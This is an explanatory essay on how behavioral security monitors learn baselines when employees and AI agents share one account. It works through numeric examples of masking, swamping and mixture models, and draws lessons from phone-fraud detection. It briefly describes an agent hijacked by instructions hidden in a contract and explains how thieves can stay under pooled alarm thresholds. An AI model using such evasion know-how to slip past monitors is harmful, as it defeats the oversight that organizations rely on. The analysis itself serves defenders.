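# Whose normal behavior should a monitor learn when humans and agents share one account?

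## What does a behavioral monitor learn, and how do agents come to share an account?

A behavioral monitor is software that learns an account's usual activity and raises an alarm when new activity departs from it. Banks run them on cards and payment accounts, and employers run them on staff logins. In corporate security, these products are called user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA), where an "entity" is anything on the network that is not a person, such as a server, database or application. Microsoft sells UEBA, and its explainer *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* describes software that keeps a baseline, or profile of typical behavior, for every user and entity and adjusts it as new data arrive.

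Companies buy these products because a stolen password still works. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of automated threat detection, calls behavior the only way to see an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. That is slightly overstated, since a colleague can also notice something and report it, but once a login has succeeded, software has little else to inspect besides what the account does.

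Behavioral monitoring has always assumed that each account is used by one person. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic analysis of who should control automated account use, observes that for most of the internet's history the account holder also operated the account. AI agents make that assumption unreliable. An agent here is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions for a person, using that person's access.

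Suppose an employee who opens about 20 files an hour sets up an agent on the same account to check old contracts, and the agent opens about 200 an hour. Both are doing legitimate work. A monitor that tracks activity only by account now has to learn what is normal for that account.

### From events to an alarm

Vendors rarely publish the details of their methods. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example because it describes every step of login monitoring, based on work done at the bank Wells Fargo.

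A behavioral monitor first collects events. Each login attempt becomes a record of a user, a device, a service, a time and a set of attributes: network address, browser, authentication method and whether the attempt succeeded. "User" here means the name on the credentials. The record has no field for who or what was acting under that name, though an unusual browser or address may give a hint.

Software then turns the events into features, which are numbers a model can compare. Some features check for novelty, such as whether this device has appeared on this account before. Others measure rarity. Ghantasala and colleagues use the negative logarithm of a smoothed frequency, which is higher for rarer events. If 2 of an account's 400 past logins fell between three and four in the morning, that hour scores about 4.9, while an hour with 60 past logins scores about 1.9. Further features compare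 the last hour's activity with the account's hourly average. For file use, the obvious features are how many files, which folders and how much data. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* adds counts of refused requests and the share of activity outside working hours, and one of its models also learns the usual order of events.

The monitor calculates the baseline from a recent window of these features, 14 days by default in Ghantasala and colleagues' method, and recalculates it on a fixed schedule, such as once a day. If an account has little history, the monitor combines its record with the average for its role. The record of an account with *n* events gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + κ), and the role's average gets the rest, where κ is a constant the operator picks. With κ at 100, a new employee's first 50 events make up a third of the baseline.

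A baseline built only from an account's own past cannot reveal that the account has been odd all along, so the method also compares it with a peer group, usually people in the same role:

peer score = (account's value − peer median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a peer from the peer median. The constant scales the result to roughly standard deviations. If the employee's colleagues open a median of 18 files an hour with a MAD of 4, the employee scores 0.3 and the agent scores 31.

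A monitor can score an hour of activity by counting how many standard deviations it falls from the account's own mean. If the employee's hourly file count has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, an hour with 30 files scores 2, and the agent's hour with 200 files scores 36. Ghantasala and colleagues instead use an isolation forest, a model that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as anomalous if very few splits are needed to isolate it. It handles many features at once, but the agent's first hour would stand out under either method.

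The last step is to set the alarm threshold. Labeled attacks are too scarce to calibrate against, so Ghantasala and colleagues base the threshold on how many alerts the security team can read. A team that can review 20 alerts a day out of 10,000 scored items sets the threshold so that the top 0.2% trigger alerts.

The method keeps flagged events out of the baseline until somebody resolves them, so that an intruder's activity doesn't become part of the norm. Events that an expert confirms as harmless go back in. On a shared account, the first burst of activity from the employee's agent raises an alarm. An analyst calls the employee, hears the explanation, and closes the case as benign. The agent's hours then enter the employee's baseline, and the average starts to drift toward a rate at which neither the employee nor the agent works. This happens without anyone making a mistake, because the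 rule has no way to mark an event as harmless but not the employee's.

Many monitors treat people and machines differently. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the checks for a person include a new device, a new application or activity at an hour the person almost never works, while the checks for a machine identity include a new network destination or a new connection between services. But the type of identity must be known in advance to choose the right checks, so an agent on the employee's account gets the ones designed for a person.

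### Why false alarms cost so much

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company scores 10,000 accounts once a day and an intruder is active on one of them. If the monitor catches 90% of intrusions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts, it will raise about 100 false alarms that day and at most one true one.

- Expected true alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 a day
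- Expected false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 a day
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.9 / 100.9, or about 1 in 112

At half an hour per alarm, the team spends 50 hours a day investigating harmless activity. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, about 1 in 12 alarms would be real. These figures generously assume an intruder on one account every day. If that happens on only one day in a hundred and the false alarm rate stays at 1%, roughly one alarm in 11,000 is real.

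If 100 of the 10,000 employees start an agent one morning and each agent sets off the monitor, the day's false alarms double. The company can hire more analysts or raise the alarm threshold, but a higher threshold also lets a thief behave more unusually without being flagged.

Ordinary work can already mislead a monitor. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI investigators on simulated company records, gives each job role its own baseline. Its fictional compliance analyst averages about 3 login events a day, with a standard deviation of 1, and reads so many files that harmless bulk reading can look like data theft. An agent working through contracts produces a similar pattern of file reads.

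Published results should also temper expectations of the detectors themselves. Ghantasala and colleagues ran a reduced form of their method on login data from Los Alamos, which include real activity by a red team (people who attack a network to test it). The method scored 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while simpler methods reached 0.76. The researchers explicitly do not claim to detect attacks better than existing approaches. The data came from ordinary enterprise logins, not accounts that people shared with AI agents, so the result is relevant to monitors in general, but the test did not measure performance on shared accounts.

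### Account, actor and principal

Much of the confusion about agents comes from using "user" for three things. The account is the login or credential under which a system records actions. The actor is the person or program that performs a given action. The principal is the person on whose behalf the actor performs it.

When the employee opens a file by hand, the employee is both actor and principal. When the agent opens it, the actor changes but the principal is still the employee. A thief who uses a stolen password is a new actor and a new principal on the same account. The log can show the same name in all three cases, although a security team would want to respond to them differently.

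Zhang and Xu build the overlap into their definition of delegation. They call delegation "identity-preserving" because the agent represents the account holder and does not become a new owner, and they limit it to what the holder may already do. That seems right as a description of authority, but it creates a problem for monitoring, because an agent that stays within the employee's permissions may never trigger an access refusal. Zhang and Xu list weaker fraud-detection signals among the legitimate reasons a platform might have for regulating automated use.

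### Three routes into the account

An agent can work inside an employee's own session, either by running in a browser where the employee has already logged in or by operating the employee's computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The service receives requests from the usual device and address, and both the employee and the agent appear under one name, so novelty checks find nothing new. The monitor has only the behavior itself to go on, such as the jump from 20 files to 200.

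When a person gives an agent their password, the log also records the agent's actions under that person's name, though the agent may connect from a different machine. Okta, which sells identity management, reports in *AI Agents at Work 2026* that 16% of employees routinely share login credentials and passwords with AI tools.

The employee can instead grant the agent a token. When the employee clicks "allow", the service issues a digital key that lets the agent read mail or files without the password. Most such grants use a standard called OAuth. An API key, a long secret string that a program presents with each request, serves a similar purpose. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports, using data from Nudge Security's customers' systems, that agents employees build inside sales databases and project trackers often run on the OAuth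 grant or API key of whoever set them up. "Your logs show the employee, not the agent," the company writes. These agents run on the platform's servers, so security software on the employee's laptop also misses them. Some services record which application held the token, which can help an investigator tell the agent from the employee. Without that record, this method also puts the actions of both under one name.

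Or the organization can give the agent its own identity, such as a bot account. The agent's 200 files an hour then appear under the agent's name, and the employee's baseline stays the employee's. However, a log entry for a bot does not by itself identify the person who gave it the task. The benefit also depends on the agent being the only user of that identity. If five agents and a nightly backup share one service account, their activity is mixed together there instead of in the employee's account.

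### How things stand in 2026

The best available figures on these routes come from a Cloud Security Alliance survey. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports that 31% of organizations let agents operate under a human user's identity, 43% use shared or generic service accounts, 52% use identities belonging to an application or workload, and 36% use dedicated agent identities. Respondents could pick several answers, and the percentages are shares of organizations, so they don't show how many agents work under a person's name. The alliance is a nonprofit, but the survey's sponsor, Aembit, sells identity and access management for agents. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, the survey covered 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026.

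The 31% may well be low, because respondents can report only the agents they know about, and the ones Nudge Security found are easy to overlook. Among its customers with at least one agent, the median organization had seven, and the agents across all these customers ran on 15 different platforms. Nudge Security sells software for finding and governing the apps and AI tools that employees use, so it too benefits if the problem looks large, but it counted agents, whereas the alliance asked people for their impressions.

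The full report of the same survey found that 32% of organizations could distinguish agent actions from human ones "very clearly", and the rest gave some lesser answer. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), describes the other 68% as unable to tell them apart clearly, and that figure has been much repeated. In answer to another question, 69% agreed, most of them only somewhat, that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator. Attribution looks patchy across these companies, which is a milder problem than the headline implies.

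The main evidence on baselines is a November 2026 survey by Abnormal AI. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 76.2% of respondents said their organizations keep baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half said they keep them for AI agents. Nearly half called their organizations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five chose very or extremely effective, leaving few in the middle. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) gives 46% as the share unable to establish safe baselines. About 72% also said they were better prepared to detect unusual behavior from non-human identities than from people, which is hard to reconcile with fewer organizations keeping baselines for agents.

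Abnormal AI sells behavioral monitoring, and a month before the survey came out it added a product called AI Agent Security (Lagonsin, 2026, *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products*). All of these numbers are also self-assessments. A team that calls itself very effective may never have tested its baselines against an intruder, let alone on an account that an agent was also using.

Other vendors' surveys found similar results, and the same caveat applies. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, reports on a survey of 600 chief information security officers by Trellix, which sells threat-detection software. It found that 78% include agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk and 63% lack sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools. The password-manager company Dashlane announced in a November release, *AI has the keys,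 and organizations are paying the price* (2026), that 72% of businesses had suffered an incident involving agents' credentials or access within a year, a category that could include both a leaked key and a serious breach.

Companies mostly monitor agents with tools they already had. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, two security practitioners, surveyed more than 300 professionals. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) writes that respondents most often secured AI with existing general-purpose tools and processes, and least often with products made specifically for AI. For the employee with the contract-checking agent, that probably means a monitor that learns one baseline for the whole account, with no separate baseline for the agent's 200 files an hour.

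## What goes wrong when one baseline is learned from two actors?

A pooled baseline combines all of an account's actions, whoever performed them. For the employee with the contract-checking agent, pooling shifts the average and makes the spread much wider than either actor's own. The wider spread is the main problem, because a monitor uses the spread to set its alarm threshold.

Statisticians call this kind of combination a mixture and write it as

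p(x) = (1 − π)h(x) + πa(x)

Here x is the number of files the account opens in an hour, h(x) is the probability that the employee opens x files in an hour when the employee is working, a(x) is the same probability for the agent, and π is the agent's share of the recorded hours. The formula assumes that only one of them works in any given hour. If both work in the same hour, their counts add up to about 220 files.

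### Where the extra spread comes from

Call the employee's mean μh and standard deviation σh, the agent's μa and σa, and the difference between the two means d. The pooled mean is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

pooled mean = (1 − π)μh + πμa = μh + πd

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the average squared distance from that mean. The employee's hours vary around μh, which itself lies πd below the pooled mean, so their average squared distance is σh² + π²d². The agent's mean lies (1 − π)d above the pooled mean, so the figure for the agent's hours is σa² + (1 − π)²d². Weighting each by its share gives

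pooled variance = (1 − π)σh² + πσa² + (1 − π)π²d² + π(1 − π)²d²

The last two terms share the factor π(1 − π)d², and what is left over, π + (1 − π), equals 1. That leaves

pooled variance = (1 − π)σh² + πσa² + π(1 − π)d²

The first two terms are the actors' own variation. The third appears only because their means differ, and it grows with the square of that difference.

Keep the employee's mean of 20 files an hour and standard deviation of 5, and suppose the agent averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20 and accounts for 30% of the hours. (These are invented figures, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.)

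- Pooled mean: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 200 = 74
- Actors' own variation: 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 400 = 137.5
- Added by the difference in means: 0.3 × 0.7 × 180² = 6,804
- Pooled standard deviation: √6,941.5 ≈ 83

About 98% of the pooled variance comes from the difference between the two means. Both actors are fairly regular, but the account looks erratic.

### Two attacks the pooled baseline misses

An alarm set at three standard deviations above the mean would trigger above 35 files an hour for the employee alone, 260 for the agent alone, and about 324 for the pooled account.

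Now a thief gets into the employee's session and takes 150 files in an hour. The monitor misses the theft because 150 is only 0.9 standard deviations above the pooled mean, although it is 26 above the employee's own mean. On another day, an attacker hides instructions in a contract, and the agent follows them and copies 300 files in an hour. The monitor misses this too, because 300 is 2.7 standard deviations above the pooled mean, although it is 5 above the agent's.

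Statisticians call this masking, where unusual data distort the baseline used to detect them. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give an example of five length measurements, all close to 6.3, one of which is misrecorded as 63.1. The error raises the mean to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, so the wrong value is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, below the usual cutoff of 2.5.

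A larger error would be no easier to detect, and neither would a busier agent. Suppose the agent supplies a share π of the hours and its mean is d above the human's. Its average hour is then (1 − π)d above the pooled mean, while the pooled standard deviation is at least √(π(1 − π)) × d. Dividing the first by the second cancels d, so the agent's average hour can score at most √((1 − π)/π) standard deviations above the mean. With a 30% share the maximum is about 1.5, whether the agent opens 200 files an hour or 20,000. With a 10% share it is exactly 3, so the average hour of an actor that supplies more than a tenth of the baseline can't trigger a three-standard-deviation alarm.

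Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend replacing the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the MAD, the scaled median distance described earlier for peer groups. On their five measurements, this exposes the wrong value, which scores above 1,200. On the shared account, if both actors' counts follow normal curves, the median is about 23 files and the scaled MAD about 9, so the alarm goes off at around 50 files and catches the thief's 150. But the monitor also flags every hour the agent works, which is 30% of the account's hours.

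This protection also fails when the agent produces most of the data. The median and MAD can withstand almost 50% contamination. No such measure can do better, because the clean data have to be in the majority. If the agent's share reaches 60%, the median rises to about 181 and the alarm line to about 353. The baseline then describes the agent, and the thief's hour falls slightly below normal.

The closest measured parallel is in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, which used a simulated company network with no AI agents sharing people's accounts. Nightly backups ran at about 30 times the daytime traffic level, and attackers sometimes copied data out through the same network. A baseline that ignored the time of day caught 2 of 14 such thefts, and all ten of its false alerts came from backups. With a separate baseline for each hour of the day, the full detection system caught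 7 of the 14, and the new volume checks raised no false alerts. The hourly baselines caught 11 when run on their own.

The experiment covered only fourteen cases, and the researcher designed the hourly baselines after seeing what the system had missed. Still, it shows that both errors came from mixing two actors in one baseline. The hourly baselines worked because backups run on a schedule, but an agent that starts whenever the employee asks for something has no fixed hours.

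### How much depends on the numbers?

The monitor misses the thief at almost any value of the agent's share of the hours. With the same means and standard deviations, the pooled alarm line rises above 150 files once that share is a little over 5%, and it stays above 150 at any higher share. Whether the monitor catches the hijacked agent depends more on the share. It would catch the agent's 300 files at a 20% share, but starts to miss them at about 25%.

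The difference in speed matters more. If the agent opened 28 files an hour with a standard deviation of 5 and did half the work, the pooled alarm line would be about 43 files an hour, compared with 35 for the employee alone. Pooling would do very little harm on this feature, although the agent and employee might still differ in which folders they open.

Using a log scale, as monitors often do for volumes, makes both attacks even easier to miss. The same account's alarm threshold is then roughly 1,000 files an hour, because the step from 20 to 200 is much larger than either actor's own variation.

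For categorical features such as folders and devices, the pooled baseline accepts anything that either actor has done. If only the agent opens the contract archive, the archive soon counts as familiar for the whole account, and a thief in the employee's session can read it without triggering a novelty check. The monitor may also accept combinations that neither actor has produced. Suppose the agent reads the archive at night and the employee works on project files by day. If the monitor tracks hours and folders separately, the hour and the folder both look normal when someone reads the archive at noon.

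### The agent's first two weeks

When the agent first arrives, the monitor makes the opposite mistake and raises an alarm for every hour of the agent's work. Rousseeuw and Hubert call it "swamping" when good data look like outliers.

How long this lasts depends on the update rule. Take the 14-day window that Ghantasala and colleagues use by default, recalculate it every night, and suppose that analysts confirm the agent's hours as harmless on the day they occur. With a plain three-standard-deviation alarm, and the agent working 30% of the hours from its first day, the account goes through these stages:

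| Days of agent work in the baseline | Agent's share of the baseline | Alarm line, files an hour | Agent's typical hour (200 files) | Thief's hour (150 files) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 35 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 1 | 2% | 104 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 2 | 4% | 139 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 3 | 6% | 166 | Alarm | No alarm |
| 4 | 9% | 188 | Alarm | No alarm |
| 5 | 11% | 208 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 14 | 30% | 324 | No alarm | No alarm |

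After three days of agent work, the monitor no longer detects the thief but still raises alarms about the agent for analysts to investigate. Two days later, most of those alarms stop too, and the security team may well conclude that the monitor has stabilized.

*From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in security logs, says that steady automated activity can become statistically normal to a learned model while remaining implausible for a human. The study makes this point in its review of earlier work and doesn't measure how often it happens, but the arithmetic supports it. If an agent logs in on 30 nights during the rarely used hour from the earlier login example, that hour's rarity score falls from about 4.9 to about 2.6, and the lower score also applies to a thief who logs in then.

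The false alarms can also weaken detection on accounts that have no agent. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* recommends trusting a detection rule less the more often it fires, with the weight

weight = s / (1 + f/10)

where s is the strength of the signal and f is the number of times the rule fires in a day. A bulk-reading rule that fires once a day keeps 91% of its strength. If 100 employees start an agent and the rule fires 100 times, it keeps 9%. A thief reading files in bulk on a colleague's account then produces a signal with a tenth of its former weight.

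In the same study, the system caught 70% of attacks that used a new malicious program, but that fell to 5% when the simulated company installed 300 harmless new programs a day. The discount is sensible in general because it removed most of the system's false alarms, but it means a harmless change on some accounts can hide an attack on others.

### When only the shares change

Suppose the employee gives the agent more work, and its share of the hours rises from 30% to 60%. The employee still opens 20 files an hour and the agent still opens 200. The pooled mean rises from 74 to 128, and the alarm line rises from 324 to about 397.

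A monitor that compares weekly averages would probably raise an alarm. Over a 40-hour week, chance alone moves the average by about 13 files, and it has just moved by 54. But an analyst who sees only the new average can explain it in several ways:

- The agent's share has doubled and neither actor has changed.
- The share is still 30%, but the agent now opens 380 files an hour.
- The share is still 30%, but somebody in the employee's session now opens 97 files an hour.

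The first explanation is harmless, and the other two could be attacks. The pooled standard deviation can help distinguish them, since it would be about 90, 165 or 49 respectively. This may fail if two things change at once, because the pooled mean and standard deviation depend on five unknowns (two means, two standard deviations and a share), and many combinations of these produce the same two values.

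*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a book about models whose data change after training, calls this mixture component shift. The data come from several sources, nobody knows which source produced which item, and the proportions change while the sources stay the same. One of its examples is a university's network traffic, which varies over the year as different groups of students come and go. A monitor that learned its norm during term time could mistake vacation traffic for a change in how people use the network.

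A change in the agent's share of the hours can also hide a theft. If the agent works 8 hours of a 40-hour week instead of 12, and a thief takes 150 files an hour during five and a half of the employee's hours, the thief gets more than 800 files and the weekly average is still 74 files an hour.

### How quickly the baseline forgets

Instead of recalculating a window, many monitors keep a running average. Cahill, Lambert and colleagues, in *Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, describe one that they used for telephone accounts at Lucent Technologies:

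A(n+1) = (1 − w)A(n) + wX(n+1)

A(n) is the baseline after n events, X(n+1) is the newest event, and w is the newest event's weight. With w at 0.05, each new call gets 5% of the weight, and the weight of every earlier call shrinks to 95% of what it was. A call made ten calls ago counts about 60% as much as the latest one. Setting w to 0.02 raises that to about 82%, which makes the baseline steadier and slower to adapt.

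This design has advantages when one person uses the account. The baseline stays up to date, a frequent caller quickly gets a personal norm, and the system stores only a small summary instead of every past call. Cahill and colleagues also keep suspicious calls out of the update, which makes the baseline less likely to include fraud.

On the employee's account, the agent produces events ten times as fast as the employee, so the earlier history quickly loses weight. After 50 agent actions, that history has a weight of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The agent takes 15 minutes to get through 50 files, which would take the employee two and a half hours.

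Suppose the monitor tracks the time between one file and the next, which averages 180 seconds for the employee and 18 for the agent. If the baseline starts at 180 seconds, 15 minutes of agent work lowers it to about 30. A thief who then takes 150 files an hour from the employee's session opens one every 24 seconds, which is close to the baseline. When the employee returns, the baseline rises back toward 180 seconds over the next few hours, because it follows whoever worked last.

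Counting events instead of hours also raises the agent's share of the baseline. The agent works 30% of the hours but opens 60 of every 74 files, so it supplies 81% of the events. The baseline can therefore reflect mostly agent activity even when a human uses the account most of the time. A smaller w only slows the loss of earlier history: at 0.005, that history keeps 78% of the weight after 50 agent actions, but only 37% after a full hour of agent work.

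Updating the baseline once a day makes it much steadier. If X is the day's average and w is still 0.05, the weight of the earlier history takes 50 days to shrink to 8%. The agent's first day, with an average of 74, moves the baseline only from 20 to 22.7. Because the baseline changes slowly, it preserves the employee's norm for longer but also prolongs the false alarms about the agent.

Cahill and colleagues object to fixed periods because a rule applied to daily totals can't respond to fraud until the day is over, after the damage is done. A monitor can avoid this delay by checking each event as it happens against a baseline it updates overnight. But daily totals combine the human's and the agent's activity before the monitor learns from it. Once a company has reduced a day to "592 files in eight hours" and deleted the detailed records, nobody can work out how many of those files the agent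 opened.

### Can a model with two peaks solve this?

The employee's counts cluster around 20 and the agent's around 200, so an obvious remedy is to replace the single mean with a mixture model. The model fits two curves to the data, each with its own mean, spread and share, and doesn't need labels for who performed each action. It would recover the figures in the example quite accurately because the curves are so far apart. It would also largely solve the problem of changing shares, since it would show that one peak had grown while neither had moved.

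Such a model flags the hijacked agent, because 300 files is 5 standard deviations above the upper peak. It also flags an hour with 80 files, because 80 falls in the gap between the peaks. The pooled baseline would not have flagged that hour.

The thief's 150 files are harder to detect. They are 26 standard deviations above the employee's mean but only 2.5 below the agent's, so the model assigns the hour to the agent with near certainty, and the monitor treats it as a quiet agent hour. Tightening the limit to 2 standard deviations would catch this thief, but it would also flag about one in 22 ordinary agent hours and still miss a thief who took 180 files.

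This last result depends on how much the agent's activity varies in the example. A count of 150 files would be 5 standard deviations below the agent's mean, and would raise an alarm, if the standard deviation were only 10. But the thief can avoid that alarm by working at the agent's usual speed, which also yields more files.

Peaks don't always correspond to actors, either. An employee who reads heavily at the end of each month can produce two peaks on their own, and an agent with three kinds of task may produce three. If two actors work at similar speeds, their curves merge into one. Two normal curves with equal shares and equal standard deviations show separate peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* notes that sources are easiest to tell apart when they don't overlap, which is also when mixing them causes the least confusion.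 That applies to separating the employee's ordinary hours from the agent's, but it doesn't help with a third actor who behaves like one of them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) makes a similar point with a plain script that behaves exactly like an AI agent.

Before the agent started using the account, a thief in the employee's session could take up to 35 files an hour without raising an alarm. That limit is 260 under the two-peak model and 324 under the pooled baseline. To restore the limit of 35, the monitor has to identify the hour as the employee's rather than the agent's, using something other than the file count.

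## What did phone and bank fraud teams learn from accounts used by two parties?

In the 1990s, thieves made calls on other people's mobile phone accounts by what the industry called cloning. Phones regularly broadcast two identification numbers without encryption, and a thief with fairly inexpensive equipment could pick them up and program them into another phone. The network treated both phones as one account and billed the owner for the calls made on both.

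*Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) describes phone cloning as a kind of superimposition fraud, in which a thief uses an account while its owner keeps using it. The carrier therefore had the same problem as a company whose employee shares a login with an agent, because one record contains the activity of two actors. But the carrier wanted to cut off the second caller, whereas the company wants the agent to keep working. None of this research involved AI agents, so its results apply to them only where that difference doesn't matter.

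Fawcett and Provost write that superimposition fraud is detectable if the owner behaves fairly regularly and the thief behaves differently. In their made-up example, the owner calls from around New York, mostly in working hours, for a few minutes at a time. The thief calls from Boston at night and hangs up within a minute. An analyst could sort these calls by eye, but Fawcett and Provost, who worked at the phone company NYNEX, wanted software to find such differences across thousands of accounts.

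### How DC-1 learned from each account

Fawcett and Provost's system, DC-1, looks for differences within each account and judges a whole day of calls at a time. They had no success with the simplest approach, which was to put everyone's calls together and train a model to recognize the fraudulent ones. A call from Brooklyn is ordinary for someone who lives there but strange for a customer in Boston. Single calls also vary too much, because honest customers sometimes make calls that look suspicious.

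DC-1 first compares the thief's calls with the owner's on accounts with known fraud. For each account, a program writes rules that separate the two. One rule treats night calls from the Bronx as fraud and has an 89% probability of being right on that account. Most rules fit only a single account, so DC-1 keeps the ones that recur across many.

Each surviving rule then becomes a monitor that measures how much an account's owner normally does what the rule describes. If an owner averages five minutes of night calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two, a night with 15 minutes scores 5. A night with three minutes scores zero, because the monitor only scores amounts above the average. Somebody who lives in the Bronx will have a much higher average, so the same rule rarely raises false alarms on their account.

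Finally, DC-1 weights each monitor's score and adds up the weighted scores for one account on one day, which Fawcett and Provost call an account-day. It raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

They explain the first step with an example about two cities. Half the customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves use each city's accounts from the other city. In the combined records, a call from New York is no more likely to be fraudulent than one from Los Angeles, so a model trained on them would learn to ignore location, even though location distinguishes the thief's calls from the customer's on each account.

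A company could make the same mistake when trying to recognize agents. Suppose half its staff work by day and run their agents at night, while the other half work at night and run their agents by day. The hour of activity would then distinguish staff from agents almost perfectly within each account, even though it would be useless for telling them apart when all accounts are pooled.

DC-1 could find these differences only because it had labels for the thief's calls, which came from billing disputes. A customer who saw strange charges agreed with a company representative on the dates when the fraud happened, and the carrier credited the calls in that period. These labels were imprecise, so Fawcett and Provost threw out credited calls to any number the owner had also called at other times. Employees don't get a bill for the files opened in their name, so nobody has a similar reason to pick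 out the ones the agent opened.

### What the tests found

The data covered four months of calls by customers in the New York area. DC-1 learned its rules from 879 accounts with more than 500,000 calls. It found 3,630 rules that applied to at least two accounts, kept 99, built two monitors from each, and ended up using 11 of those 198 monitors.

The data for profiling, training and testing came from about 3,600 accounts. In each of ten runs, the researchers trained the detector on 10,000 account-days and tested it on 5,000 from different accounts. A fifth of the account-days contained fraud. They put the cost of a false alarm at $5 of an analyst's time and the cost of missed fraud at 40 cents a minute.

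| Detector | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls and impossible travel | 82% | $17,578 |
| Jump in total usage | 88% | $6,938 |
| Best single DC-1 monitor (evening calls) | 89% | $7,940 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | 90% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 |
| DC-1 and the hand-built methods | 92% | $5,078 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a detector that never raises an alarm is right 80% of the time. DC-1 cut costs by 70% compared with doing nothing, but watching for a jump in total usage already cut them by 62%. This is a problem for monitoring shared accounts, because usage also jumps when an employee starts using an agent.

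Fawcett and Provost also tested whether learning within each account mattered. They trained two models on 100,000 calls pooled from many accounts, then gave them the same help as DC-1, including a baseline for each account. Each model reached 88% accuracy, and its errors cost about $8,600. DC-1's errors cost 37% less, which is good evidence that comparing the two callers within each account helped.

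The comparison with the hand-built methods is less certain. An earlier version of the work, *Combining Data Mining and Machine Learning for Effective User Profiling* (Fawcett and Provost, 1996), reported 94% for the hand-built detector and 91% for DC-1. Fawcett and Provost later discovered that some of the hand-built methods came from a study whose accounts overlapped with the test data. After they strictly separated those accounts from the test data, the hand-built detector scored below DC-1.

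The test also contained far more fraud than a carrier would normally see. Cahill and colleagues say fraud typically affects 4% to 6% of accounts a year, and warn that tests with much more fraud make a system look better than it is. Fawcett and Provost found that DC-1 could adapt to a different level of fraud only if they reset its threshold. A detector tuned for 20% fraud became increasingly wasteful as fraud grew rarer.

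### The month without fraud

For each account, DC-1 begins with 30 days of calls known to be free of fraud. Cahill and colleagues object that this rules out any account where fraud starts sooner. On accounts shared with agents, the same requirement would rule out anyone who sets up an agent in their first week at work or whose agent was already running when the company installed the monitor.

If an employee worked alone for a month before starting the agent, that month provides a clean baseline, but it will go out of date. Phone companies could collect more clean data after every fraud because they shut the thief out. A legitimate agent stays, so the employer gets no more clean data unless it can label the agent's actions or switches the agent off for a few weeks.

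A European research project tried to detect phone fraud without labels. In *Detecting Cellular Fraud Using Adaptive Prototypes*, Burge and Shawe-Taylor kept two running profiles of every phone, one based mostly on recent calls and one that gave more weight to older calls. A large gap between the two meant that behavior had recently changed. After two weeks of building profiles, the system caught 75% of the fraudsters and wrongly flagged 4% of valid subscribers. In this early trial, all the fraudsters were people the carrier had already caught making overlapping calls.

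Burge and Shawe-Taylor could learn from raw network records because fraud was too rare to affect the records much. But the contract-checking agent supplies 81% of the events on its account, so raw records would mostly describe the agent. Comparing recent behavior with older behavior would also produce alarms whenever the agent started or stopped. In one of their examples, a sudden drop in activity triggered the alarm, and an agent finishing a batch of contracts would cause the same drop.

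### Comparing an account with a profile of fraud

Cahill and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need a fraud-free month. They give each account a signature, an estimate of how likely it is to make different kinds of call, such as long calls, night calls or calls to a certain area code. They use a new account's first call or two to choose its starting signature, which is borrowed from similar customers. They also build a fraud signature in the same form from known fraudulent calls.

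The score of a new call x compares the two:

score = log(F(x) / A(x))

F(x) is the probability of such a call under the fraud signature, and A(x) is its probability under the account's own signature. Suppose 1% of an owner's calls are overnight. If 20% of thieves' calls are overnight, the score is log(20), or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. If only 1% of thieves' calls are overnight, the score is zero. A call gets a high score only if it is unusual for the account and also looks like fraud.

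This is a real advantage for a shared account, because the score can ignore behavior that is merely odd.

The score also determines what the signature learns:

- A call with a negative score updates the signature.
- A call with a high positive score does not.
- A call with a small positive score updates it with some probability, which falls to zero as the score rises.

One suspicious call is usually not enough to raise an alarm, so the system flags an account when the average of its recent high scores passes a limit.

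### What this rule does with a harmless agent

Suppose a company applies the method to files. The employee takes 60% of their files from project folders and 1% from the contract archive. Thieves take 20% from project folders and only 0.5% from the archive, because they prefer payroll and customer data. The agent reads nothing but the archive, and each new event gets a weight of 0.05. (These figures are invented too.)

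| Folder | Share of thieves' files | Share in the employee's baseline | Score | Share after 50 agent files | Score after 50 agent files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract archive | 0.5% | 1% | −0.7 | 92% | −5.2 |
| Project folders | 20% | 60% | −1.1 | 4.6% | +1.5 |

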